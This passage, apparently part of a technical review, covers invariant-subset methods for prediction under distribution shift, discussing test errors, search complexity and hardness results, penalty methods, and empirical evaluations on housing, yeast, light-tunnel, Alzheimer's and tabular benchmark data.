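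Their real data come from the 1990 US census and give the median house value and six features for 20,640 neighbourhoods in California. They treated the 25 largest counties as environments and divided them into five groups of neighbouring counties. They trained each forest on 20 counties, and the table gives its largest squared error over the five counties left out.

| Counties left out | Ordinary forest | Minimax risk | Minimax regret | Negative reward |
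|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.452 | 2.295 |
| Group II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.403 | 0.485 |
| Group III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.946 | 1.683 |
| Group IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 0.839 | 1.004 |
| Group V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.546 | 1.063 |

Minimax risk had the lowest error in four of the five groups, and its improvement over the ordinary forest was statistically significant in three. In 200 further tests with five randomly chosen counties left out, it beat the ordinary forest 126 times. Minimax regret did slightly to moderately worse than the ordinary forest in four groups. Negative reward did worst in those four, because it shrank the predictions towards zero.

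The comparison favours minimax risk, because the score is the largest squared error, which that version minimises in training. A score based on regret could rank the forests differently. Minimax regret did best in group II, where prediction errors were relatively small. Freni and colleagues suggest that such low-error counties have little influence on minimax risk, which concentrates on the counties that are hardest to predict.

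House values in Marin, San Francisco and San Mateo were hard to predict from almost any other county's data. But when Freni and colleagues trained and tested a forest within each county, the errors were fairly similar across all 25, so noise alone doesn't explain why these three were hard. Their house values seem to relate to the features differently than elsewhere, and errors caused by that difference raise both risk and regret.

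## What happens when the invariance test errs or the features are many?

Risk, regret and negative reward all rank a list of candidates, which for invariant subsets comes from a statistical test. The test can accept an unstable subset, which then tends to be selected because its unstable features lower the training error. It can also reject a stable subset, and the analyst then loses useful features.

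These mistakes increase the risk by very different amounts in the three-feature system. If the test accepts the full set and the analyst picks it, the risk at I = 10 is 4.36 instead of 0.5. If the test's only mistake is to reject {X1, X3}, the analyst falls back on {X3}, with a risk of 0.667.

Invariant causal prediction can tolerate wrongly accepting a subset, because this error can shrink the intersection that Peters and colleagues report but can't add a false cause to it. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) describes a method that also looks for indirect causes, but its guarantee requires a test that can detect some of the unstable subsets. Picking the most predictive accepted subset depends heavily on detecting unstable subsets, because a single undetected one with a low training error can be selected.

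### Weak shifts and small samples

Detection depends on the amount of data and on how much the training environments differ. The table shows this for the regression on all three features, with two training environments whose shifts are equal and opposite. The test compares the two environments' mean residuals on fresh data, at the 5 per cent level.

| Training shifts | Weight on X2 | Observations per environment for an 80 per cent chance of detection | Risk at I = 10 if accepted |
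|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.25 | 0.32 | about 205 | 10.6 |
| ±0.5 | 0.286 | about 65 | 8.5 |
| ±1 | 0.2 | about 36 | 4.36 |
| ±2 | 0.091 | about 51 | 1.25 |
| ±10 | 0.005 | about 800 | 0.498 |

Mild shifts are the worst case, because they are hard to detect and the regression still gives X2 a large weight. Very strong shifts are also hard to see in these residuals, but only because the regression hardly uses X2, so the mistake is harmless. (The Chow test refits the regression in each environment and doesn't lose power in this way.)

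If the shift is the same in every training environment, no amount of data will reveal it. Suppose the thermometer X2 has an offset of +1 in both training buildings. The regression on all three features then fits both buildings equally well, and a valid test at the 5 per cent level accepts that feature set as invariant 95 per cent of the time.

A high p-value is therefore not evidence of invariance. With shifts of ±1 and ten observations per environment, the test accepts the full set about 71 per cent of the time and gives it a p-value above 0.5 in about a fifth of samples, compared with half for an invariant subset. A confidence interval for the difference in mean residuals is more informative. With this little data, it extends about 0.56 either side of the estimate, so even an observed difference of zero is compatible with the true difference of 0.4.

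### Choosing the threshold

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested how their results depend on δ, the p-value a subset must exceed to pass, using their simulation with six features, three training environments and 100 repetitions. At δ = 0 every subset passes, so the algorithm picks the full set and becomes pooled regression. Above some critical value no subset passes, and the algorithm returns the subset with the largest p-value.

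This fallback is a weak rule because p-values don't measure how well each subset predicts. Elsewhere, the paper describes a different fallback, predicting the mean of Y.

In the three-feature system with ten observations per environment, the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold δ | Chance of wrongly accepting the full set | Chance of wrongly rejecting {X1, X3} |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89% | 1% |
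| 0.05 | 71% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 50% |

The usual threshold of 0.05 limits the less harmful of the two mistakes. If the analyst expects shifts as large as 10, raising δ to 0.2 makes the mistake that adds 3.86 to the loss much less likely, but makes the one that adds about 0.17 more frequent. If future shifts stay below 1.87, the full set predicts better and a low threshold does no harm.

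Averaging over the accepted subsets reduces the effect of a wrong acceptance. A more cautious analyst can report the predictions of all accepted subsets and, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suggest, the union of their intervals. For the earlier readings of X1 = 1 and X3 = 3, the union of the four invariant subsets' 95 per cent intervals for Y runs from −2.8 to 3.6, compared with 0.6 to 3.4 for {X1, X3} alone.

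Wrongly accepted subsets can widen the union but don't weaken its coverage guarantee. With δ = 0.05, the test accepts a given invariant subset at least 95 per cent of the time, and that subset's interval contains Y 95 per cent of the time. The union therefore contains Y at least 90 per cent of the time, provided the subset is also invariant in the test environment. Raising δ to 0.2 reduces the number of accepted subsets but lowers the guarantee to 75 per cent.

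### Why every invariance test needs assumptions

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that tests of whether two variables are independent given a third have a limit that more data can't remove. An invariance test is one of these tests, because invariance requires Y to be independent of the environment label given the features in S.

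Suppose the features are continuous, and a test may wrongly reject independence at most 5 per cent of the time for every continuous distribution in which independence holds. By the theorem, such a test detects any real dependence at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the sample size, so it does no better than rejecting at random.

A continuous measurement can hide information in its later decimals. Suppose the tenth decimal of the heater setting is always even in one building and odd in the other. The exact setting then reveals the building, so the building label adds nothing once the setting is known, and {X1} counts as invariant. But a sample from these buildings can look just like one in which the relation between heater setting and temperature really does change between buildings. A test that has to allow for every such hidden pattern therefore can't detect ordinary instability.

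If the features take only a few values, the analyst can avoid the problem by comparing the environments separately at each value. Otherwise, a useful test has to rule out some distributions by assumption. The Chow test, for example, assumes a linear relation with Gaussian noise. If the true relation is curved and the buildings use different ranges of heater settings, a straight line leaves different mean residuals in each building. The test then rejects a stable subset, and more data makes this error more likely.

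Shah and Peters propose a test, the generalised covariance measure, that moves the assumption into the choice of regression method. In this setting it works as follows:

1. Regress Y on the features in S.
2. Regress the environment label on the same features.
3. Test whether the two sets of residuals are correlated.

The test is valid in large samples if the two regressions are accurate enough, which mainly means that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. Many flexible methods can achieve this. However, the test measures only an average covariance, so it misses environments that change only the noise in Y, or that raise Y at some feature values and lower it equally at others.

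### Searching when there are many features

More features mean more tests, and therefore more chances for an unstable subset to pass. If one of ten features is unstable, 512 of the 1,024 subsets contain it. The computing time also grows quickly, although much less so for the greedy search that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues timed alongside the full one:

| Features | Subsets | Full search | Greedy search |
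|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 0.067 seconds | 0.037 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.57 seconds | 0.040 seconds |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | not feasible | 1.21 seconds |

At the speed of the ten-feature search, a full search would take about 19 days with 30 features and 53 years with 40.

One remedy is to screen the features first. The analyst fits a Lasso to the pooled data, keeps the features with nonzero coefficients and searches all subsets of those. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data, screening doesn't change the result of the search if faithfulness holds and the whole Markov blanket is kept. Any irrelevant features that remain only make the search slower. The Lasso keeps all the relevant features if their coefficients are not too small and the features are not too strongly correlated.

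Pfister and colleagues also suggest screening features by their correlation with Y, which is riskier. If sunlight falls on the thermometer X3 and some buildings are sunnier than others, X3 is stable only when sunlight is also included as a feature. But sunlight is uncorrelated with the room temperature, so correlation screening tends to drop it, and the search then has to reject X3 too. The Lasso can keep sunlight because it fits all the features together.

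Greedy search avoids screening by moving through the subsets one feature at a time:

1. Start by testing all subsets with a single feature.
2. If any pass, move to the one with the lowest training error. If none pass, move to the one with the smallest test statistic, which is the one closest to passing.
3. Test every subset that differs from the current one by adding or removing one feature, and choose among them in the same way.
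4. After a set number of steps, return the accepted subset with the lowest validation error.

This search has no theoretical guarantee, because some features may help only when added together. Starting from {X1}, adding X3 alone makes the subset unstable and adding sunlight alone barely changes the training error, but adding both helps. If there are also many irrelevant features, the search has little basis for trying sunlight before any of them.

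The greedy search nevertheless did well in simulations. With 15 causes of Y and 15 other features, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues found that it had lower errors than the other methods they could run. When they added 30 irrelevant features to their six-feature system, the greedy search and the Lasso followed by a full search each beat pooled regression at every number of training environments.

Pfister and colleagues instead test a random sample of subsets after screening, and find that about 1,000 are often enough. They suggest limiting their size and sampling mostly around the size that seems necessary for a stable, predictive subset.

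Sampling works better for averaging than for picking one subset. With 15 features there are 32,768 subsets, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 3 per cent chance of including any particular one. But an eighth of all subsets contain both X1 and X3 and leave out X2, so the sample would include about 125 of these. If the condition instead specified whether each of ten features was included, only about one subset in the sample would meet it.

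### Why no fast method works in every case

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, show that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, not just in existing algorithms. They consider a simplified problem with two environments, where the analyst knows all the covariances exactly and only has to decide whether any subset of features has the same nonzero best linear predictor in both.

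They prove that this problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it (one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input size) would imply that every problem whose solutions are quick to check also has one. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a question about invariant subsets. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. The translation has three steps:

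1. Each clause has eight combinations of values for its three terms, and seven of them satisfy it. Create one feature for each of these seven, plus one extra feature for the whole formula. A formula with k clauses gives 7k + 1 features.
2. In the first environment, make the features uncorrelated and give each a coefficient of 1. The regression on any subset then gives every member a weight of 1.
3. In the second environment, choose the covariances so that the weights stay at 1 only for certain subsets. These contain the extra feature and exactly one feature per clause, and no two of their features give the same variable opposite values.

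Each nonempty invariant subset then corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula. A fast test for the existence of an invariant subset would therefore be a fast test for whether a formula has a solution. Because the numbers of solutions match, Gu and colleagues can also show that the problem stays hard when there is at most one such subset. (This version of the proof uses a randomised translation.)

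If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get close to an invariant predictor when one exists, even if fairly large errors are allowed. Sparse regression is easier to approximate, because the Lasso is fast and still predicts reasonably well when it selects the wrong features.

The construction also shows why testing only small subsets is risky. Every nonempty invariant subset in it has k + 1 features, so a search limited to k features finds none of them. *Invariant Ancestry Search* can limit subset size and keep its guarantee only because the guarantee concerns false causes, and the method may then miss some true ones.

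These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that a typical dataset is hard. They also don't prove that an algorithm must test all 2^p subsets.

### Penalties instead of tests

A penalty can replace the accept-or-reject decision. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, choose the linear predictor f that minimises

Σ_e E_e[(Y − f)²] + γ · Σ_j Σ_e (E_e[(Y − f)·X_j])²,

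where e runs over the environments and j over the features that f uses. The first part rewards accuracy. The second is zero only if the prediction error is uncorrelated with every feature used, in every environment. This means that f is already the best linear predictor from those features in each environment, so refitting it there would change nothing.

In the three-feature system, the constant has to count as a feature that f always uses, because otherwise the penalty is the same for offsets of +1 and −1. The pooled regression on all three features then scores 0.8 + 0.08·γ. The regression on {X1, X3} scores 1, so it beats the three-feature regression when γ is above 2.5, and a somewhat larger γ is enough for it to beat every predictor that uses X2. If the analyst first subtracts each environment's mean from its data, as Gu and colleagues assume in their hardness proof, the offset disappears,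 so the penalty can't detect it.

Fan and colleagues prove that the method finds the right predictor when γ is large enough. The main condition is that any subset containing a feature correlated with the remaining noise has different best linear predictors in at least two training environments. They also bound the method's error in finite samples. Earlier methods for this general linear model had no such bound.

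However, the penalty applies only to the features in use, so the objective jumps whenever a feature is added or removed. The method replaces the invariance test, but minimizing the objective still requires a search that takes exponential time.

*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) trains a predictor of Y against other functions, one for each environment, that use the same features to detect patterns in its errors. The predictor is trained to minimise both its own error and the patterns the other functions can detect. This extends the idea to nonlinear relations, and treating the inclusion of each feature as a probability makes it possible to train with gradient methods. Gu and colleagues report that this works well in practice, but training is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

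Their own method gives up some generality for speed:

1. For each feature, go through the subsets of at most k features that contain it, and measure how much the best linear prediction from each subset varies between environments.
2. Record the smallest variation as that feature's penalty weight.
3. Fit a pooled regression with a Lasso-type penalty, which multiplies the absolute size of each coefficient by its penalty weight and by γ.

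With 100 features and k = 2, this requires considering 5,050 subsets instead of 2^100. The final step is as easy to compute as an ordinary Lasso.

In the three-feature system with k = 1 and an intercept, the penalty weights are 0 for X1 and X3 and about 0.58 for X2. As γ rises from 0 to about 0.87, the coefficient of X2 falls steadily from 0.2 to 0. At the halfway point, the predictor is 0.45·X1 + 0.1·X2 + 0.45·X3, the average of the regressions on the full set and on {X1, X3}. The analyst can therefore choose the degree of protection instead of only keeping or dropping X2.

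With a large γ, the method recovers the invariant predictor if each of the predictor's features belongs to some invariant subset of at most k features. The thermometer and the measurement of sunlight, for example, need k = 2. Gu and colleagues show that increasing k to the size of the invariant subset removes this condition, but the number of subsets to check then becomes exponential again in the worst case.

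### Fast search with a known graph

The hardness result assumes that the analyst has only data. An analyst who knows the causal graph needs no invariance tests, but may still face a long search if there are hidden variables, because the surgery estimator checks exponentially many interventional predictors.

*Finding Invariant Predictors Efficiently via Causal Structure* (Lee, Rahman and Kocaoglu, 2023) gives a polynomial-time alternative called ID4IP. It starts with the largest set of variables, including Y, in which every member affects Y through other members and chains of hidden common causes connect all the members. If the environment directly changes any variable in this set, no invariant interventional predictor exists and the algorithm stops.

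In the room where an unrecorded number of people affects both the heater setting and the temperature, the set contains the heater setting and the temperature, so the algorithm stops if environments change how people set the heater. If the heater affects the room only through a measured radiator output, the set contains only the temperature, and the algorithm can predict the temperature as if someone had set the radiator output from outside.

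When it can continue, ID4IP treats the direct causes of this set as if an intervention had fixed their values, and uses the set's other members as ordinary features. It then tries to add children of Y and variables that share a hidden cause with Y, as long as the environment doesn't directly change their corresponding sets. A greedy step looks for the features that give the lowest loss. Lee and colleagues prove that ID4IP finds at least one invariant predictor whenever the surgery estimator could, but they don't prove that it finds the best one.

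The experiments compared ID4IP with the surgery estimator on random graphs with 16, 25 and 32 observed variables and half as many hidden ones. With 32 variables, the surgery estimator found no predictors in the first 100 seconds. ID4IP found predictors faster, often with lower test errors than the best the surgery estimator found within ten minutes.

They also ran both methods for up to two minutes on two partly simulated datasets. One uses a network of 11 proteins and related molecules in human cells, and the other uses a patient-monitoring network with 37 variables. The table shows the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

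| Method | Protein network | Patient-monitoring network |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery estimator | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ID4IP | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Both searches did equally well on the smaller network, so the gap on the larger one is due to the time limit rather than a better kind of predictor. Both methods also used a graph supplied in advance, and either can return a predictor that is not invariant if that graph is missing an arrow.

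## Do subsets chosen this way predict better on real data?

In a simulation, the researcher can make sure that the equation for Y never changes and that the training environments disturb the right features. Nobody can guarantee this for real data, and few tests have used it. In four of the tests below, researchers used the data to choose the features. In the fifth and largest, they compared all the available features with smaller sets they had picked using causal knowledge.

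The tests differ in what changed after training and in how the researchers scored the predictions:

| Data | Training environments | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast genes | normal yeast; yeast with one gene deleted | a further deletion | squared error on one sample |
| Light tunnel | three settings of the device | a setting that an opponent picks | mean squared error |
| Alzheimer's severity | four age groups | three other age groups | largest mean squared error |
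| Mouse liver genes | two diets | no new environment | known related genes found |
| 16 tasks in health, work, education and politics | one or more groups | new groups | accuracy |

### Deleting genes in yeast

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. The data contain 160 samples of normal yeast and 1,479 samples in which biologists had deleted one known gene. The normal samples formed one training environment, and all the deletion samples together formed the other. Each gene took a turn as the target:

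1. Use a Lasso to find the ten genes that best predict the target.
2. Pick one of the ten for which there is a deletion sample, and set that sample aside.
3. Run Algorithm 1 on the subsets of the ten genes, using the remaining data.
4. Predict the target's activity in the sample set aside.

If the deleted gene affects the target, the target's activity changes too, and a regression that uses the gene still works. If the gene only responds to the target, or shares a cause with it, deleting the gene doesn't change the target's activity, but the regression predicts that it will.

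The test covered 39 problems in which the deleted gene was a cause of the target and 269 in which it wasn't. Pooled regression did well in the first group but badly in the second, where always predicting the target's average did comparatively well. Only Algorithm 1 gave reasonable predictions in both groups, and its errors were similar to those of a regression for which the gene to leave out was known in advance. Algorithm 1 also made fewer severe mistakes than pooled regression in the 269 non-causal problems.

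The test was demanding because the training data contained no deletion of the gene in question. The search had to use the effects of other deletions to detect any instability in the gene's relation to the target.

However, each prediction is for a single sample, so the individual errors are noisy. The labels "cause" and "not a cause" come from a statistical definition of a causal effect, not from independent knowledge of yeast biology. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues deliberately chose 269 hard problems by requiring a very strong correlation between the target and a non-causal gene. Pooled regression would probably do better on typical genes.

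They also tried a dataset about schools, where Algorithm 1 did no better or worse than pooled regression. They suggest that the environments in that dataset were too similar, but they don't give the figures.

### An opponent in a light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues used a laboratory device with a coloured light source and, at each of three positions, an infrared sensor and a visible-light sensor. The target is whether the infrared sensor at position 1 reads above a threshold. The seven features are the red, green and blue settings of the source (RGB) and the four sensor readings at positions 2 and 3 (ir_2, vis_2, ir_3 and vis_3).

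The readings at position 3 were unreliable by design. After measuring the target, the device adjusted a small infrared lamp and a polarizing filter near these sensors based on the target's value. Both the lamp and the filter responded to the target in two of the three training environments, to different degrees, but not in the third. This made ir_3 a very good predictor in training.

An opponent then chose new settings for the lamp and filter to push the average prediction down. The opponent had 49 candidate settings, ranked by distance from a reference setting, and a bound limited the choice to the nearest ones. Kühne and colleagues report results for bounds that allow 1, 2, 5, 12 and 24 settings, so the results leave out the 25 most distant settings, which include the strongest reversals of the training pattern. Five of the nearest 24 do reverse the response of the lamp or filter, but only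 mildly.

Stabilized classification chose {RGB, ir_2, vis_2} from the training data alone. An analyst relying on the published partial graph of the device would have used only RGB, because that graph shows no link between the sensors other than the light source. Tests on the training data contradict the graph, and Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden influence such as background light. If they are right, the readings at position 2 contain stable information about the target that the graph does not show.

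The opponent could lower the average prediction substantially only when the predictor used all seven features. When the opponent could choose from at least five settings, stabilized classification had the lowest error, matching a classifier that had been given the same subset in advance and beating the classifier that used only RGB.

In all five of these settings, the lamp and filter respond no more strongly than they did in training. But in two of them, the filter responds to the target and the lamp doesn't, which never happened in training. The two devices have opposite effects on ir_3, so switching off one of them can considerably change the relation between ir_3 and the target. So a test shift can be harmful even if it is no larger than the training shifts.

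The measurements are real, but the researchers controlled what could change. They measured the target before the lamp and filter moved, so no intervention could affect it, and they reused the same light settings and target values in all 49 cases. The experiment also does not test whether averaging helps, because only one subset passed both screening steps. Picking the most predictive accepted subset would have given the same features.

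### Alzheimer's disease in different age groups

Liu and colleagues used Alzheimer's data to predict a questionnaire score for how well patients manage everyday activities. The seven environments are age groups, from under 60 to over 85, with 27 to 240 patients each. In each of three repetitions, they trained on four randomly chosen groups and tested on the other three.

The table gives the largest mean squared error over the test groups and the standard deviation of the error across them, for seven of the ten methods compared.

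| Method | Largest error | Standard deviation between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimated worst-case risk | 0.890 | 0.038 |
| Surgery estimator | 1.069 | 0.129 |
| Anchor regression | 1.138 | 0.159 |
| Algorithm 1 of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues | 1.165 | 0.198 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 1.176 | 0.155 |
| IB-IRM | 1.222 | 0.113 |
| All features | 1.399 | 0.299 |

Every method in the table had a lower maximum error than the regression on all features. Algorithm 1 reduced it by 17 per cent, and the search for the lowest worst-case risk reduced it by 36 per cent. That search selected six of the 22 brain regions. The surgery estimator, which picks by validation loss, selected the patient's gender and seven regions, four of which the search also selected. As in the simulations, subsets with a low validation loss tended to have a high maximum error.

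The evidence for these differences is weaker than their size suggests. The experiment used only three of the 35 ways to choose four training groups out of seven. The two best methods differ by 0.18, and each result has a reported spread of about 0.1. The groups are also small. If prediction errors are roughly normal, a mean squared error of 1 measured on 27 patients has a standard error of about 0.27. The comparison between methods is somewhat more precise because they are all tested on the same patients.

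Some of the difference may come from the type of model rather than the choice of features. Liu and colleagues used neural networks for their own predictors, and they attribute part of their advantage over anchor regression to anchor regression's assumption that relations are linear.

### Finding related genes in mice

The mouse study by Pfister and colleagues covered 57 inbred strains fed either a low-fat or a high-fat diet. The data give the protein levels of 3,939 genes in 315 liver samples. In the main example, the target is the level of Hmgcs1, a gene involved in making cholesterol. The aim was to find other genes that work with Hmgcs1 and sort them into stable and unstable ones.

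The analysis kept the 50 genes most strongly correlated with the target, sampled 5,000 subsets of at most six genes, and tested how stable each subset was between the two diets. It was repeated on many subsamples of the data to record how often it selected each gene. A gene counted as a finding if it was selected often enough to keep the expected number of false findings at or below one.

A standard database lists 25 genes in the cholesterol pathway, and the data cover 15 of them besides Hmgcs1. Many of the genes found were among these or in a neighbouring pathway. In a broader test, Pfister and colleagues took seven pathways, used each gene in them as the target, and measured how many other genes from the same pathway each method ranked near the top. On gene-activity data for the ribosome pathway, stabilized regression beat all its competitors, including the Lasso and instrumental variables,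 and in most other cases it did at least as well as they did. On protein data, though, simply ranking genes by their correlation with the target often worked very well.

None of this tests prediction in a new environment, because both diets were in the training data. With only two diets, holding one out would leave the stability test with nothing to compare. We also have no independent record of which relations depend on diet, so the division into stable and unstable genes remains unchecked. Some genes scored high on both measures, so the data were not enough to classify them.

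### Sixteen tasks in which all features did best

The main contrary evidence comes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). The paper covers 16 classification tasks, such as predicting diabetes, unemployment, voting and death in hospital, and tests models on groups absent from training. In the diabetes task, the groups differ by race.

They sorted the features by hand, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner:

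- Causal features almost certainly affect the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- Arguably causal features include all of these, as well as features that may also respond to the target and features that plausibly affect it.
- Anti-causal features almost certainly respond to the target, and an effect on the target is hard to argue for.

Education and former smoking are causal features for diabetes. Obesity and healthy eating are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change a person's weight and diet. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

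| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training groups and the new ones, up to error bars. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with only the causal features came last. From the training groups to the new ones, the causal models' accuracy fell significantly more than that of the full models in seven tasks. It fell less in only one, hospital mortality, where the causal models simply predicted the more common outcome.

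Five of the tasks have anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant in the training groups, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new groups. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new groups in all five tasks. This fits the theory of the stable blanket, in which an effect of Y is worth including as long as nothing disturbs it.

Nastl and Hardt argue that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, so they don't regard their results as a refutation of it. The data may omit important causes, and the groups may differ too little for causal features to have an advantage. They also offer a simple explanation for the success of the full models. If groups differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best classifier on all features is the same in every group. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues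 started from the same assumption, known as covariate shift.

### What this implies for choosing subsets from data

The causal sets in these tasks came from expert judgement, not from an invariance test. Nastl and Hardt ran neither Algorithm 1 nor stabilized regression. They ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it returned causes in only one, but that method isn't meant for choosing features for prediction. Eight of the 16 tasks had fewer than two training groups with enough data, so they could not have searched for invariant subsets in those tasks.

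One of their checks is relevant to subset search in general. For each task, they drew 500 random subsets of the features and looked for any that significantly outperformed the full set in new groups. Only a few did, all in one task. If leaving out features often produced large gains, some of these subsets should have shown them.

However, the check can easily miss smaller possible gains. Suppose one of the 25 diabetes features is harmful and the other 24 help. If each feature has an even chance of inclusion, a random subset has a one in 33.6 million chance of leaving out only the harmful one. A typical random subset drops about half of the useful features, which can hurt prediction more than removing the harmful one helps.

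The exception was a task that involved predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. Every random subset that beat the full set on that task left out the skill the question tests, such as rounding, even though that skill is clearly a cause of the outcome. Sorting features by causal role would therefore have kept the one feature worth removing. An invariance test might have excluded it if its relation to the target also varied between the training groups.

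Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied to the study by looking at how much each feature's relation to the target changed between groups. They examined income, public health coverage and voting, three tasks with especially large gaps between causal and full models. Nastl and Hardt had classed many of the features with the largest changes as causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task. For many non-causal features, the relation hardly changed.

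Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that hidden variables distorted the relations. Possibly, too, a true cause's relation to the target varies between settings when the other causes are left out. In the income task, for example, race could relate differently to income in two states because education differs between them. Under any of these explanations, the hand-picked sets were not invariant subsets, so the comparison does not show how invariant subsets would perform. The reply doesn't show this either, because it includes no new results on the 16 tasks with features chosen for their stability.

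Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, note that ordinary training often beats invariance-based methods on other realistic benchmarks too. They give two reasons: the training environments usually don't determine which features are invariant, and even a truly invariant subset may predict poorly in the environment where it is used.

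### How strongly the unstable features changed

In the yeast and light-tunnel tests, experimenters directly disturbed a feature that pooled regression relied on. The 16 tasks compare existing groups of people, and no one tried to break the link between a useful feature and the target.

Machlanski and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small simulation. The target is Y := a·X + s·(b·R) + noise, where X is a stable feature, R is a set of unstable ones, and s is 1 in training and either 1 or −1 in the test environment. The regression on all features did better than the regression on X alone when s stayed at 1, and worse when s changed to −1.

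If X and R are uncorrelated with mean zero, b·R has variance v, and the noise has variance 1, then the regression on all features has a risk of 1 + (1 − s)²·v and the regression on X alone has a risk of 1 + s²·v. These are equal at s = ½, so using R lowers the risk as long as its relation to Y keeps more than half of its training strength. If the relation reverses completely (s = −1), the risk is 1 + 4v with all features and 1 + v with X alone.

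The simulation concerns stability rather than causes. R appears in the equation for Y, so it is a cause of Y in a structural causal model, and changing s changes that equation.

Salaudeen (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, similarly proposes that a benchmark can show the benefit of causal methods only if misleading correlations reverse in the test data or become much weaker relative to the noise. If models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also reliably more accurate on the test distribution, the benchmark may not meet this condition. Nastl and Hardt's results follow that pattern, since the feature sets ranked the same in the training groups as in the new ones.

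Nastl and Hardt themselves say causal methods may help with two medical tasks, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside the hospital and predicting deaths in hospital after a change of computer system. Both involve a change in how the data arise, such as who receives care or how staff record it, and not just in the mix of patients.

### Average or worst-case error

Which method performs best can also depend on the score used. Liu and colleagues reported the largest error over three test groups, while Nastl and Hardt reported accuracy on all of a task's new data combined.

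For example, suppose the analyst in the three-feature system tests two regressions in ten new buildings, one on all three features and one on {X1, X3}. The thermometer X2 has an offset of +1 or −1 in nine of the buildings and 5 in the tenth. The full regression has a risk of 0.4 in each of the nine and 1.36 in the tenth, so its average risk is 0.496. The regression on {X1, X3} has a risk of 0.5 in every building. The full regression has a slightly lower average risk, but its largest risk is almost three times as high.

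Accuracy can also hide differences, because it changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold between two labels. In the diabetes task, the accuracies of all the feature sets and the constant prediction were within about one percentage point of each other in new groups. Nastl and Hardt repeated the analysis with balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight, and reached the same conclusions. They did not score the worst group separately.

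### Using a few labels from the new environment

An analyst who can collect some labelled data in the new environment doesn't have to guess how far it has shifted. Kostin and colleagues study how many labels it takes to benefit from a list of candidate subsets. They fit a linear regression on each candidate with the training data and then use the new labels in two steps:

1. Discard every candidate that is too far from a regression fitted to the new data alone. If none remain, use that regression.
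2. Combine the remaining candidates into one predictor, discard those too far from it, and repeat until the list stops changing.

The first step protects the analyst from doing much worse than someone who ignores the training data. The second finds the best candidate if its risk is lower than that of the others by order log(M)/n, where M is the number of candidates and n the number of new labels. It also needs plenty of training data and a limited change in the distribution of the features. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. Even with two candidates and unlimited training data, no method can reliably exploit a gap much smaller than 1/n. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new labels may need a larger gap, of order 1/√n.

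In linear causal models, larger shifts produce larger gaps in risk between subsets, so labels are most useful where the choice of subset matters most. At I = 10 in the three-feature system, the regressions on all features and on {X1, X3} differ in risk by 3.86, and a handful of labels would usually tell them apart. At I = 1.5, the full set is better, but choosing the wrong regression adds only 0.05 to the risk. By the 1/n rule, the analyst would need about 77 times as many labels to detect that difference.
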